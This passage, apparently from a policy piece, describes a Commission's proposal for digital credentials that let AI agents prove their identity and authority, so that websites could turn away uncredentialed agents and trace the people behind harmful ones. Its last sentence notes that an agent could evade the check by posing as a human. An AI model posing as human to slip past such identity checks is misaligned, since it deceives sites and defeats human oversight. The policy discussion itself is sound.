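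The Commission also suggests digital credentials that would let an agent prove its identity and its authority to act. A scammer won't present one voluntarily, but a website could refuse agents without one, as a bank refuses to open an account for someone without identification. The person behind a harmful agent would then be easier to trace, unless the agent could get in by posing as a human.
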